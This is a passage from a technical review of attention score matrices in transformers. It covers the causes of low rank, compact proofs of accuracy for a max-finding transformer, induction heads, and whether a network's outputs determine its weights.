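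The lower rank had little effect on prediction quality. With a decay of 0.1 on the feed-forward layers, test perplexity (lower is better) was 11.72 without decay on attention, 11.67 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25. Such a model can therefore have low rank even when a higher rank would give almost the same loss.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in larger models. In OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters, a decay of 0.1 left the score matrices near the full rank that the head dimension allows. Raising it to 1.0 roughly halved their rank, while the product of value and output weights stayed close to full rank. A decay of 0.1 may not be equally strong in both experiments, because AdamW multiplies the decay by the learning rate at each step and the total effect also depends on the length of training. The result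 for the larger models fits Lee's finding that the score matrix of a typical GPT-2 head is far from low-rank.

Kobayashi and colleagues also looked for signs of the nuclear-norm penalty in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In most heads, each row of W_Q had almost the same length as the corresponding row of W_K, and the L2 penalty nearly equalled the nuclear norm. Weight decay should produce both results, but they are not strong evidence that it lowered the rank. If the head dimension is much smaller than the input dimension, the rows of a random matrix are nearly orthogonal and equally long. Random W_Q and W_K of the same scale therefore give approximately the same results before any training, when W still has full rank. Comparing runs at different decay strengths, as in the smaller models, is much more informative.

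### Low rank from small initial weights

A head can also learn a low-rank score matrix without weight decay if its weights start very small. Chen and Luo (2025) analysed this case in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, using a one-layer transformer for binary classification. In their model, all weights start as random Gaussian numbers of size ε, and the attention layer feeds into a small feed-forward network.

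In the first stage of training, the value and feed-forward weights grow while the keys and queries barely move. Attention is almost uniform at the start, and the output is a product of the value matrix and two feed-forward weight matrices, so its size is of order ε³. The keys and queries affect the output only through deviations from uniform attention, which contain two more small factors and are of order ε⁵. Chen and Luo prove that the value matrix undergoes condensation, meaning its columns line up with a single direction, the sum of all inputs weighted by their labels.

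In the second stage, the value and feed-forward weights have almost stopped changing, and the keys and queries obey

dW_Q/dt = F W_K, dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q.

Chen and Luo write the score matrix as W_QW_Kᵀ, with the query first. The matrix F is a sum over the training examples and stays constant during this stage. It measures how the loss would respond if each query direction attended more to each key direction. If F has singular values f₁ > f₂ > …, the keys and queries amplify each other along each pair of singular vectors, and the corresponding part of the score matrix grows like exp(2fᵢt). The part with the largest singular value grows fastest, so the rescaled score matrix approaches rank one, which Chen and Luo call rank collapse.

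The equations hold only while the keys and queries are small, which limits how long the collapse can continue. Suppose the keys and queries grow from size s to size 1 during this stage, and f₂ is half of f₁. The leading components then grow by a factor of 1/s, and the second ones by only 1/√s. Apart from random constants, the second singular value of the score matrix ends up s times the first. With s = 0.01 the matrix is close to rank one, but with s = 0.5 it hardly collapses at all. The task affects the result through F, and the initial scale determines how strongly training exaggerates the differences between the singular values of F.

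A merged score matrix would instead change at rate F, so after a short time it would be a multiple of F, with the same rank. This happened in the second gradient step of the one-group classifier, where the position block had rank one because the gradient did.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Condensation requires certain products of the value and feed-forward weights to have matching signs and directions, and in simulations nearly all of these conditions held within 200 steps. The second stage requires the value and feed-forward weights to settle while the keys and queries are still small. Rank one also requires F to have a single largest singular value. Chen and Luo observed both stages on synthetic data and in a two-layer model trained on Wikipedia text without layer normalization, with the rank of the keys and queries falling sharply while the loss was on a plateau. The synthetic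 runs used AdamW, whose usual settings include weight decay, so initialization may not be the only cause of the falling rank in those runs. Training also continued after the collapse, and the theorem does not cover what happens to the rank then.

Leftover initial weights can also hide a low-rank update. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in sequence with no nonlinear steps between them. If the target has rank r and each weight matrix starts as a scaled orthogonal matrix, training changes at most 2r singular values of each matrix individually. The others stay equal to one another, and weight decay shrinks them together. In an example with 30 dimensions and a target of rank 3, only six singular values changed individually,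 but each full weight matrix still had 30 nonzero singular values because the initial weights supplied the rest. Balzano and colleagues stress that no comparable theory exists yet for nonlinear networks, but subtracting the initial matrix before computing the rank is easy in any network.

### Telling the four causes apart

A low-rank score matrix may come from the target, weight decay, scarce data or small initial weights. The final matrix may look the same in all four cases, but changes in training affect it differently depending on the cause. The table shows how the number of large singular values should change if one cause is mainly responsible.

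| Change to training | Target | Weight decay | Scarce data | Small initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train one merged matrix | same | rises | rises | rises |
| Remove weight decay | same | rises | depends on initial weights | same |
| Add much more data, keeping decay equally strong relative to the loss | same | same | rises | same |
| Start from larger weights | same | same | same, if decay acts long enough | rises |

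Replacing the head's two factors with one merged matrix is the best first test of what causes the low rank. Decay and small initial weights lower the rank only because the head multiplies two factors. Scarce data lower it by allowing many good fits, so that decay or initialization determines which one is learned. If the merged matrix has just as few large singular values, the target is the likely explanation. This is likely the case for the one-group classifier, whose low rank arose in a merged matrix. If the number of large singular values rises, the other three changes can narrow down the cause.

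The causes can also combine. With little data and no decay, small initial weights may keep the rank low on their own, so removing decay would have no visible effect. A safer test uses at least four runs, covering every combination of two decay settings and two initial scales. Before comparing the runs, one should centre any position table to remove softmax shifts, subtract the initial score matrix to remove leftover random weights, and check that the rank is well below the head dimension to rule out a limit set by the architecture.

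The sample size can change the learned matrix without changing its rank. In the task Cui and colleagues studied, more data shifted the best solution from attending by position to attending by content, while the rank stayed at one. The matrix's alignment with each candidate direction should therefore be measured at several sample sizes and from several random starts.

If the experimenter controls the task, the most direct way to test whether the target causes a low rank is to change the target. In the teachers of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the merged matrix has rank 1 for a fixed set of tokens and rank 8 for average pooling over nine pools. If a factored head with room for rank 8 stays near rank 1 after the same change, something other than the target must be keeping its rank low.

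## Finding the largest number: turning a reading of the weights into a proof

People reading an approximately low-rank score matrix usually ignore its small components, but these could still change the output on some inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by turning readings of the weights into proofs, each of which gives a lower bound on the share of all possible inputs that a particular trained transformer answers correctly.

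The task is to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on it from different random seeds. Each has a single layer with one attention head, 32-entry vectors and no feed-forward part. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible ones. Their average accuracy over all possible sequences was 0.9992. The models are small enough to run on every input, so one can compare each proved bound on accuracy with the true value.

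### Multiplying out the weights

These transformers add position codes to the token vectors, so the score matrix has no separate blocks. But with only 64 numbers and four positions, one can compute the scores for all combinations and split those instead. Let e(t) be the vector for the number t, pᵢ the code of position i, and p̄ the average of the four codes. The input at position i is

e(tᵢ) + pᵢ = (e(tᵢ) + p̄) + (pᵢ − p̄).

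The last position produces the answer, so the number q in that position supplies the query. Multiplying out the two parts of the key input separately gives

score of key i = A(q, tᵢ) + B(q, i).

The token table A is 64 × 64, and the position table B is 64 × 4. In both, each row belongs to a query, so the left singular vectors describe queries. The model divides all scores by √32, or about 5.66, before the softmax.

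Multiplying out the value weights in the same way gives a copying table, which lists how much attending to each number raises the logit of each possible answer, and a smaller table for positions. A fifth table describes the effect of the last number through the skip connection. Together the five tables reproduce the model's output exactly.

### One ranking for every query

The token table is very close to rank one. Its largest singular value is around 7,800 and the next is around 13. The ratio of the first to the second averages 620 across the 151 models.

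The left singular vector is nearly constant, with every entry close to 1/8, and the right singular vector rises steadily with the number. The rank-one part therefore gives every query the same ranking of the keys, with larger numbers scoring higher. After division by √32, the score rises by an average of 1.236 from one number to the next. At that average step, a number receives exp(1.236) ≈ 3.44 times the attention of the number just below it, about 12 times that of the number two below, and about 41 times that of the number three below.

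For the sequence 50, 49, 20, 10, this puts about 77% of the attention on 50. The sequence 50, 49, 49, 49 is much harder. The weight on 50 is 3.44 and the three copies of 49 have a combined weight of 3, so 50 receives only 53% of the attention. If the head copies both numbers equally strongly, the output still favors 50, but only narrowly.

If every row of the table rose linearly by this amount and had a mean of zero, the table would have a singular value of about 8,300. The ranking can therefore account for all of the large component, and a softmax shift probably contributes little to it.

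One component is enough because all queries need the same ranking, even though the position of the largest number varies between inputs. Gross and colleagues trained separate key and query weights with a weight decay of 0.01, which may also have helped keep the other components small.

The position table matters much less. Its entries have an average size of 0.31 after scaling, enough to change an attention ratio by about a third. When Gross and colleagues set the whole table to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, a difference well within the variation between models.

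In the copying table, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row for all but the smallest six or seven numbers. Those numbers are the maximum in only about 0.01% of sequences. The head therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

### From a reading to a guarantee

Setting a table to zero and measuring accuracy shows the average effect on the inputs tested. A guarantee that covers untested inputs requires a different method. Gross and colleagues write a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and they prove by hand that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model, and the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

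A program that always returns zero gives a valid but useless lower bound on the model's accuracy, while one that runs the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, interviewed Gross about the options in between. Someone with no understanding of the model can run it on half the inputs and prove a lower bound of at most 50%. A good reading of the weights should give a higher bound for the same amount of computation.

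The saving comes from leaving part of the scores uncomputed. Suppose the program computes the rank-one part of the token table exactly, but for the leftover scores it computes only a limit r on how much they can change the difference between two keys. If the largest number is g steps above another number, its scaled score is higher by at least

1.236g − r.

The leftover scores may favour the largest number or be close to zero. The program has not checked which, so the guarantee has to hold for the least favourable case. Gross and colleagues call replacing the scores with their worst case a pessimal ablation. Replacing them with zero or their average would be a reasonable experiment, but for some weights the program would then return more than the true accuracy, and the hand-written argument would be false.

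### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every model. The table gives the average certified accuracy and the approximate number of operations for some of them. "QK" refers to the attention scores.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2 million |
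| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 0.349 | 2 million |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 | 4 million |
| Low-rank QK, SVD only | 0.284 | 4 million |
| Quadratic QK | 0.316 | 2 million |

The cubic proof simplifies each sequence by replacing all the numbers that are neither the maximum nor the query with copies of one of them. Because a head's output is a weighted average, the model is right on a sequence if it is right on every simplified version of it. The proof therefore checks about 87,000 combinations of three numbers, with different numbers of copies, instead of 16.8 million sequences. The accuracy it proves is about five percentage points below the true accuracy, partly because it assumes the worst order of the numbers.

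This approach also works for longer inputs. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

The sub-cubic proof avoids checking three numbers at a time. It counts a sequence as correct only if each other number either equals the maximum or is at least some gap g below it, and it assumes the worst entries of the copying table for the smaller numbers. A computationally heavy search finds suitable gaps in advance, so the proof only has to verify them. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, about 6.9% of sequences have too small a gap and count as errors, even though the model gets most of them right.

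The program loses more accuracy when it takes the worst case of several terms separately. For example, suppose one term is 10 for one query and 0 for another, while a second term is −10 and 0 for the same queries. The sum is always zero, but adding the separate minima gives −10. The averaging trick reduces this error by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minima. Without it, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

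The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the full token table. Replacing that table with a low-rank part and a limit on the leftover scores lowers the guarantee only slightly, to 0.675, with the best available limit. The replacement saves no computation at this size, and the total computation grows at the same rate because the program still multiplies out the full copying table.

The SVD-only variant reaches only 0.284. The appendix defines the singular-value limit as √2 times the largest singular value of the residual, which is the table left after subtracting the rank-one part. The factor √2 is the length of a vector with one 1 and one −1, which gives the difference between two entries in a row when multiplied by the residual. For a typical model, the limit is √2 × 13, or about 18. Dividing by √32 gives about 3.3, which is between two and three steps of the ranking.

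This limit cannot explain the whole drop to 0.284. For the strategies that use it, Gross and colleagues fitted a line relating the certified share of accuracy to the ratio of the first two singular values, which gives about 0.56 at a ratio of 620. The SVD-only figure is probably also lower because it lacks the averaging trick. Leaving out that trick alone lowered the bound in the sub-cubic proof by 35 points. In the fit, models closer to rank one tend to get better guarantees, though the ratio explains only 41% of the variation between models.

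### How small errors compound

To find tighter limits, Gross and colleagues removed the leading directions from each of the four matrices whose product is the token table: the query and key weights, and the token vectors on either side. The remaining parts looked like random noise. Their product is a small table of leftover scores, and the task is to limit how far two entries in the same row can differ.

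In the closely examined model, the true answer is 1.85. Computing it exactly requires multiplying out the full product, which a short proof is meant to avoid. The methods that take less computation give much higher limits.

| Method | Limit on the difference | Limit after scaling, r | Smallest safe gap | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.85 | 0.33 | 3 | 85% |
| Multiply out part of the product, then bound the rest | 7.94 | 1.4 | 4 | 80% |
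| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.9 | 4 | 80% |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 7.6 | 9 | 57% |
| Bound differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 17 | 17 | 30% |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 483 | none | 0% |

The last two columns come from a rough calculation. Attention to the largest number typically puts its logit at least 7 above that of any other answer, while attention to a smaller number can put a wrong answer up to about 43 ahead. Let w be the attention on the largest number. The model is then certain to be right if 7w exceeds 43(1 − w). If the other three numbers are all g steps lower, this requires

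exp(1.236g − r) > 3 × 43/7, or g > (2.91 + r)/1.236.

The share of sequences with a single largest number and a gap of at least g is N²(N + 1)²/64⁴, where N = 64 − g.

The actual proofs for this model certified an accuracy of 78% with partial multiplication, and 29% with the matrix-by-matrix method combined with a bound on the skip connection that is quick to compute. The rough calculation comes this close partly by luck, because it ignores the skip connection, the position tables and ties. But it shows how a loose limit on the scores greatly reduces certified accuracy. Even with no leftover scores, the safe gap would be 3, so about 15 points of the loss come from the crude treatment of the copying table.

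The limits grow because the methods that use less compute assume that errors line up. The four leftover matrices have largest singular values of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, whose product is about 30, but the largest singular value of the actual product is only 7.6. The two figures would be equal only if each matrix sent the direction it stretches most to the direction the next matrix stretches most. For example, suppose one matrix keeps only the first coordinate of a vector and another keeps only the second. Each has a largest singular value of 1, so a limit based only on those values must allow for a product of size 1, even though the actual product is zero.

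If the leftover matrices had a known structure, a short argument might show that their errors do not line up. Gross and colleagues found no such structure, so the only reliable check was to multiply the matrices. The quadratic proof avoids that multiplication and guarantees 0.316 instead of 0.675. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why random errors don't build up from one component to the next. In that case, a proof could remain weak even if the reading behind it is correct.

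### Typical inputs and all inputs

The leftover scores are negligible for most inputs, as the ratio of 620 between singular values suggests. About 85% of sequences have a single largest number at least three steps above the rest. In these sequences, the rank-one part gives the largest number a score advantage of at least 3.7, while the leftover scores in the closely examined model can change that advantage by at most 0.33. This is good evidence that the low-rank part explains the model's typical behaviour.

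The closest comparisons determine whether the low-rank part is all that matters. The large singular value measures a ranking that spans 63 steps and appears in every row, but the choice between 50 and 49 depends on a single step of about 1.24. A leftover difference of 0.33 is about a quarter of that step. In the worst case, it lowers the attention ratio between neighbouring numbers from 3.44 to about 2.5. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the three copies of 49 would then together get more attention than the 50. The ratio of singular values compares the sizes of whole tables, so it does not show this risk.

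The leftover scores are not entirely random either. When Gross and colleagues filled the four leftover matrices with random values of the same size, the largest difference within a row was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13 over 100 samples. The trained model's 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. The model's errors are larger for larger numbers. They suggest this is because the next number is usually further below the maximum when the maximum is large, so a little noise does less harm.

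The models are right on 99.9% of inputs, including most of those counted as errors in the short proofs, so a weak guarantee does not show that the leftover scores cause mistakes. The gap between 0.284 and 0.9992 reflects the possible errors that a particular proof cannot rule out.

### Later work on compact proofs

Two follow-ups from late 2024 applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare explanations of networks that combine two permutations of five objects. An earlier explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for all 100 networks. The paper's more detailed explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force takes.

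For roughly half the networks, the new explanation also gave a guarantee of zero. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many did depart from the proposed mechanism, so the failed proofs had revealed a gap in their understanding. They treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't treat a failed proof as strong evidence against one, because the worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

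In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. Attention in these models is constant, so the difficult part is the feed-forward layer. They found that the layer's neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under a curve. The spacing of the rectangles limits the error of the whole sum, so they could derive an informative error bound without running the layer on every pair of numbers. Knowing this structure let them bound the error in a way that Gross and colleagues could not for their leftover matrices.

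*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general standard for grading explanations, because the tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. In the interview with Filan, Gross said the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became mainly a way to measure how well people understand them.

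Gross also told Filan that randomness was the biggest obstacle to larger proofs. Noise that averages out in practice is hard to bound in the worst case. Confirming that 1,000 random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another takes about 500,000 dot products. One remedy being studied was to fine-tune a network until the noise is small enough to bound. Slides from a 2024 talk at the Topos Institute also list sampling and heuristic arguments as alternatives, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

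The most recent step is an attempt to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers from a single short list of active features. The paper shows how, in principle, a crosscoder can supply a proof for the model. The error limit at layer l obeys

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + new error at layer l,

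where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The compounding is explicit here. If K is 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to about 10, even before adding any new errors.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total input from features. A training penalty on the other features raised this to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for single feed-forward layers, but the errors are still too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

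## Two layers and more: induction heads and what the function determines

The small networks examined so far have one attention layer, whose inputs are the original content vectors and position codes. A second layer receives vectors that already combine several tokens and positions. A block that compares content with content in the first layer may therefore compare something else in the second.

### What a second-layer block compares

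Let A be the score matrix of the second layer and V the value weights of the first, including any output weights. In the first layer, position k takes an average z̄ₖ of the input vectors, weighted by its attention. If the layer has no skip connection, position k passes only Vz̄ₖ to the second layer. The second-layer score of key k for query q is then

(Vz̄ₖ)ᵀA(Vz̄_q) = z̄ₖᵀ(VᵀAV)z̄_q.

In a deeper network, a later layer has the effective score matrix

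M = PᵀAP,

where P is the product of the value weights of all earlier layers. M compares averages of the original inputs, so one can cut it into content and position blocks again. A itself can be misleading. Suppose content vectors and position codes have the same length, and V exchanges them. If A then has only a position block, M has only a content block, so the layer selects by content.

The position block of M also needs a different interpretation. The position part of z̄ₖ is an average of the position codes that k attended to in the first layer, so it describes those positions rather than k's own.

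Most transformers have skip connections, so position k passes on zₖ + Vz̄ₖ. The second-layer score then has four terms:

zₖᵀAz_q + zₖᵀ(AV)z̄_q + z̄ₖᵀ(VᵀA)z_q + z̄ₖᵀ(VᵀAV)z̄_q.

Each of the four matrices has four blocks, and all sixteen blocks come from the same A, so they overlap unless V writes to directions that the original inputs don't use. Some theoretical models avoid this overlap by appending the attention output to the input vector instead of adding it. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove that this "disentangled" form is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer, but its vectors at least double in length with every layer.

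### An induction head in a standard transformer

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If the token A was followed by B earlier in the input and A appears again, the head predicts B. This takes two layers. In the first, the position of B attends to the position before it and copies A. In the second, the latest A attends to positions that copied A and retrieves B from there.

The position of B must hold both tokens, because the query uses A to find the position and then copies B from it. With a single head and no skip connection, the position could pass on only an average of the two vectors, with no record of which token came first.

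Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a standard attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer on this task. Each input had eight pairs of tokens, an item and its label, followed by a repeat of one of the items, and the network had to output that item's label. There were 32 possible tokens and 32 possible positions, and each training step used new random pairs.

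As in the transformers of Gross and colleagues, the score matrices have no separate blocks, so Muşat and colleagues multiplied the weights by every vector that could be part of their input. The second layer's input is a sum of token vectors, position codes, and the versions of both that the first layer's value weights produce. Scores are linear in the key and in the query, so a table of scores between all these vectors describes the layer on every possible input.

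In the first layer's table, the largest entries are in the position block, one place off the main diagonal, and make each position attend to the one before. In the second layer's table, the largest entries are on the diagonal of the block that compares the token retrieved by the key with the query's own token (VᵀA in the expansion above). The output weights then copy the token that the second layer retrieves. The other blocks contain mostly noise from the random initial weights and the training samples.

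These blocks are sparse but far from low-rank. An exact one-place shift on 32 positions has rank 31, and all its nonzero singular values are equal. A diagonal block that matches 32 tokens has rank 32. As with the pooling and cycle-graph teachers, the table is easier to read than the singular vectors.

The network's size probably helped keep the tables clean. Its vectors have 2,048 entries, while the tokens, positions and their retrieved versions occupy at most 256 directions. In such a large space, even random directions are nearly perpendicular.

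### Nineteen numbers

To explain this structure, Muşat and colleagues analysed a smaller model that appends attention outputs and merges the key and query weights. Its N items and labels are random vectors with D entries, redrawn for each sequence. Item i has a random position code pᵢ, and its label has the code Rpᵢ, where R swaps the two halves of a vector. The repeated item at the end has no position code.

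Their first theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, that training uses the population loss, and that rotating the content vectors or the position codes leaves the data distribution unchanged. Every block is then either zero or a multiple of the identity matrix I, except that blocks comparing position codes may also include a multiple of R. The model has 28D² weights, or 7,168 for D = 16, but only 19 numbers vary. The proof uses the same kind of symmetry argument as the proof for the one-group classifier.

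Only three of the 19 numbers became large in training:

| Weights | Block | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer scores | αR, comparing position codes | each label attends to its item |
| Second-layer scores | βI, comparing the key's retrieved content with the query's content | the final item attends to the matching label |
| Output | γI, reading the content retrieved by the second layer | the network outputs that label |

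The first row works because applying R twice leaves a vector unchanged. When the label of item i attends to item i, the score is α pᵢᵀR(Rpᵢ) = α|pᵢ|². The score would be the same if the item attended to its label, but the label comes later, so the mask hides it.

When Muşat and colleagues trained only α, β and γ and held the other 16 numbers at zero, the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly earlier. The induction head therefore does not depend on another mechanism to start forming.

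### The output comes first and the first layer last

A second theorem shows that, of the three numbers, the output weight γ passes 1/2 first, after a time of order N, followed by β and then α, both after a time of order N². The proof assumes that only these three numbers change, starting at zero and following the gradient in infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the input vectors are all perpendicular to each other and have length one, and that the query always repeats the last item.

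At the start, attention is uniform, and the second layer retrieves an average of all items and labels. The correct label has a weight of 1/(2N) in that average, so a positive γ lowers the loss slightly, from 1 to 31/32 at best for N = 16. Once γ is positive, attending more to the correct label in the second layer lowers the loss further. The untrained first layer already adds a small amount of each item to its label, which is enough for β to start growing. The gradient of α contains β as a factor, so α starts growing last.

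A head can meet the threshold of 1/2 and still barely favor the correct label. With N = 16 and α = β = 1/2, the correct label receives 3.2% of the second layer's attention, compared with 3.1% under uniform attention. At α = β = 8, it would receive about 99%.

The time needed for accurate attention should still grow like N². While attention is spread out and γ is close to 1, the equations of Muşat and colleagues reduce approximately to

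dβ/dt = e^α/(2N²), dα/dt = βe^α/(2N²).

Dividing one by the other gives α ≈ β²/2, and both numbers shoot up at a time of about 2.5N².

For some time, then, the second layer's score matrix has a visible matching block while the first layer retrieves almost nothing for it to match. Someone who read only that block would conclude too early that the network had an induction head.

### A causal graph in the first layer

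Nichani and colleagues had studied a more general task a year earlier. A graph shared by all sequences assigns each position at most one earlier position as its parent. Each token's distribution depends on the token at the parent position, but the transition probabilities are new for every sequence. To predict the next token, the network has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself. If every position's parent is the position before it, the solution is an induction head.

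The trained weights can store the graph, which never changes, but not the transition probabilities. In experiments with two-layer disentangled transformers, the first layer's position block converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, a table that marks each position's parent. The second layer had one large block, a multiple of the identity that matches the last token with the tokens the first layer retrieved. This pattern appeared for several graphs.

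The proof shows how the weights come to encode the graph. For each query position, the first gradient is largest at the earlier position whose token carries the most information about the query's token. That position is the parent, because every other earlier token is related to the query's token only through it. At the end of training, a position with a parent puts all but a fraction of order 1/T of its attention on that parent, where T is the sequence length. A position without a parent attends about equally to all visible positions, so its scores stay close to zero. As in the one-group classifier, training from zero produces a centred table, here a centred adjacency matrix.

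The order of learning in this proof differs from that of Muşat and colleagues only because Nichani and colleagues prescribe it. They train the first layer alone, with a small multiple of the identity already in the second layer, and then the second layer alone. Muşat and colleagues train the layers together, and the second layer's block grows first.

When each position has several parents, Nichani and colleagues construct a solution with one first-layer head for each parent. Networks with two or three heads learned this solution in training. There is no proof that training reaches it, because the heads would first have to become different from one another. Yüksel and colleagues later studied this difficulty on the Markov chain.

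### Does the function determine the weights?

These examples infer a mechanism from the weights. The mechanism would be specific to one training run if a network with completely different score matrices could produce the same outputs. But if the outputs determine the score matrices, every network of the same kind that computes the function must have the same ones.

Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) showed in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that the function of one softmax head determines both its score matrix and its value weights, unless the value weights are zero. They conjectured that the function of a deep network almost always determines the effective score matrices and the product L of all the value weights. They counted the independent directions of change in two-layer networks of eight different widths, and the counts agreed with the conjecture. In January 2026, *Identifiable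 Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still listed the deep softmax case as open.

Konda proved it in October 2026, for softmax and for every other normalizing function that has a convergent power series and satisfies the conjecture's conditions. The theorem for softmax assumes that

- each layer has a single head, with no mask, no skip connection and no feed-forward part;
- the input vectors can vary freely, at least in a small region around zero;
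- L is not zero;
- no effective score matrix before the last layer is antisymmetric, meaning equal to minus its transpose.

Any other network of this kind that computes the same function then has the same L and the same effective score matrices. The last two conditions exclude only a set of weights of measure zero.

The theorem does not determine the key and query factors, or even the matrices A of the later layers. One can multiply one layer's output by an invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's weights. This can rearrange the blocks of A in many ways, but PᵀAP stays the same.

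The theorem does not cover the induction head, which needs a mask and something like a skip connection. Konda lists both as open problems. Henry and colleagues believe that skip connections would create no new ambiguity.

### Why deeper layers are harder to detect

Konda's proof recovers the layers one at a time. If all tokens equal the same vector m, every attention average is also m, so the output is Lm. This determines L. Next, take two tokens m + εz and m − εz, with ε small. Working out the softmax for one layer gives

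mean of the outputs = m + ε² z(zᵀMm) + …,

half their difference = ε³ z(zᵀMz) + ….

One can recover M from the change in the mean. The tokens that reach the second layer differ only by order ε³, so that layer shifts the mean by order ε⁶. One can subtract the known effect of the first layer, recover the second layer's matrix from what remains, and do the same for each later layer.

If the whole input shrinks towards zero, each layer's matrix first affects the output at a particular order of the Taylor series:

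| Layer | Order of the differences between incoming tokens | First derivative order that depends on its matrix | Rough size of the effect for inputs of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 9 | 19 | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 4 | 27 | 55 | 10⁻⁵⁵ |

The last column ignores constants and assumes matrices of moderate size. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, which is too few to detect the third layer. These orders describe behaviour near zero, and larger inputs can reveal much more.

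Small query and key weights cause the same problem. Konda examined a three-layer network with 96 weights. Of the 96 directions in weight space, 44 have no effect on the function, 12 because of factor freedom and 32 because of changes of coordinates between layers. The other 52 do affect it, but when the query and key weights were small, a standard calculation found only 40 of them. Finding the remaining 12, which belong to the last layer's score matrix, required a calculation with 120 digits. In a simpler test with a single unknown weight, output noise of about 10⁻⁷ was enough to make the typical error larger than the weight.

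This difficulty matters to anyone checking a claim about a deep layer through the network's outputs, but someone who has the weights can avoid it by computing PᵀAP directly.

### When a later matrix can be anything

The condition on antisymmetric matrices excludes cases in which one layer hides the next. Take the tokens a = (1, 0.5) and b = (1, −0.5), and let the score of a key k for a query q be k₁q₂ − k₂q₁. The keys a and b score (0, 1) for the query a and (−1, 0) for the query b. These two pairs of scores differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the softmax, so both queries give b about 73% of their attention, and both outputs are (1, −0.23).

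The same thing happens for any two tokens and any antisymmetric matrix. If such a layer comes second in a three-layer network, the third layer receives two identical vectors, and every way of averaging them gives the same result. The third layer's score matrix therefore has no effect on the output, and no test of inputs and outputs could establish even whether it is zero.

With three or more tokens, a nonzero antisymmetric matrix generally keeps some differences between them, but a zero matrix still removes them all. If the first layer of a two-layer network has M = 0, every position receives the same plain average, so the second score matrix can be anything without changing the output.

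A useful score matrix can have this effect as well. In the token-selection teacher from the discussion of pooling and graphs, every query attends to the same fixed set of tokens. A layer that does this perfectly gives every position the same output. Without skip connections, a second attention layer would have nothing left to select, so reading its scores would be meaningless. Skip connections prevent this by keeping each position's own vector in the sum.

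### Free inputs and fixed position codes

Softmax shift lets different score matrices produce the same attention pattern only for some sets of inputs, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. For a change ΔW in the score matrix to act as a shift, zᵀΔWz' must be the same for every key z. If z can be any vector near zero, including zero itself, this forces ΔW = 0.

Fixed position codes remove that freedom. Suppose each input consists of d content entries and a one-hot code for one of D positions. Let u have zeros in the content entries and ones in the position entries, so that u·z = 1 for every key z. Then, for any vector w, the change ΔW = uwᵀ adds the same number, w·z', to all the scores for the query z'. At least d + D of the (d + D)² entries are therefore undetermined in effect. The classifier's first experiment has d = 4 and D = 6, which makes this at least 10 of 100 entries.

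Morrow (2026) points out in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that a bias added to the keys works like such a shift. The bias doesn't affect the output, and its gradient in Morrow's training runs was zero up to rounding error.

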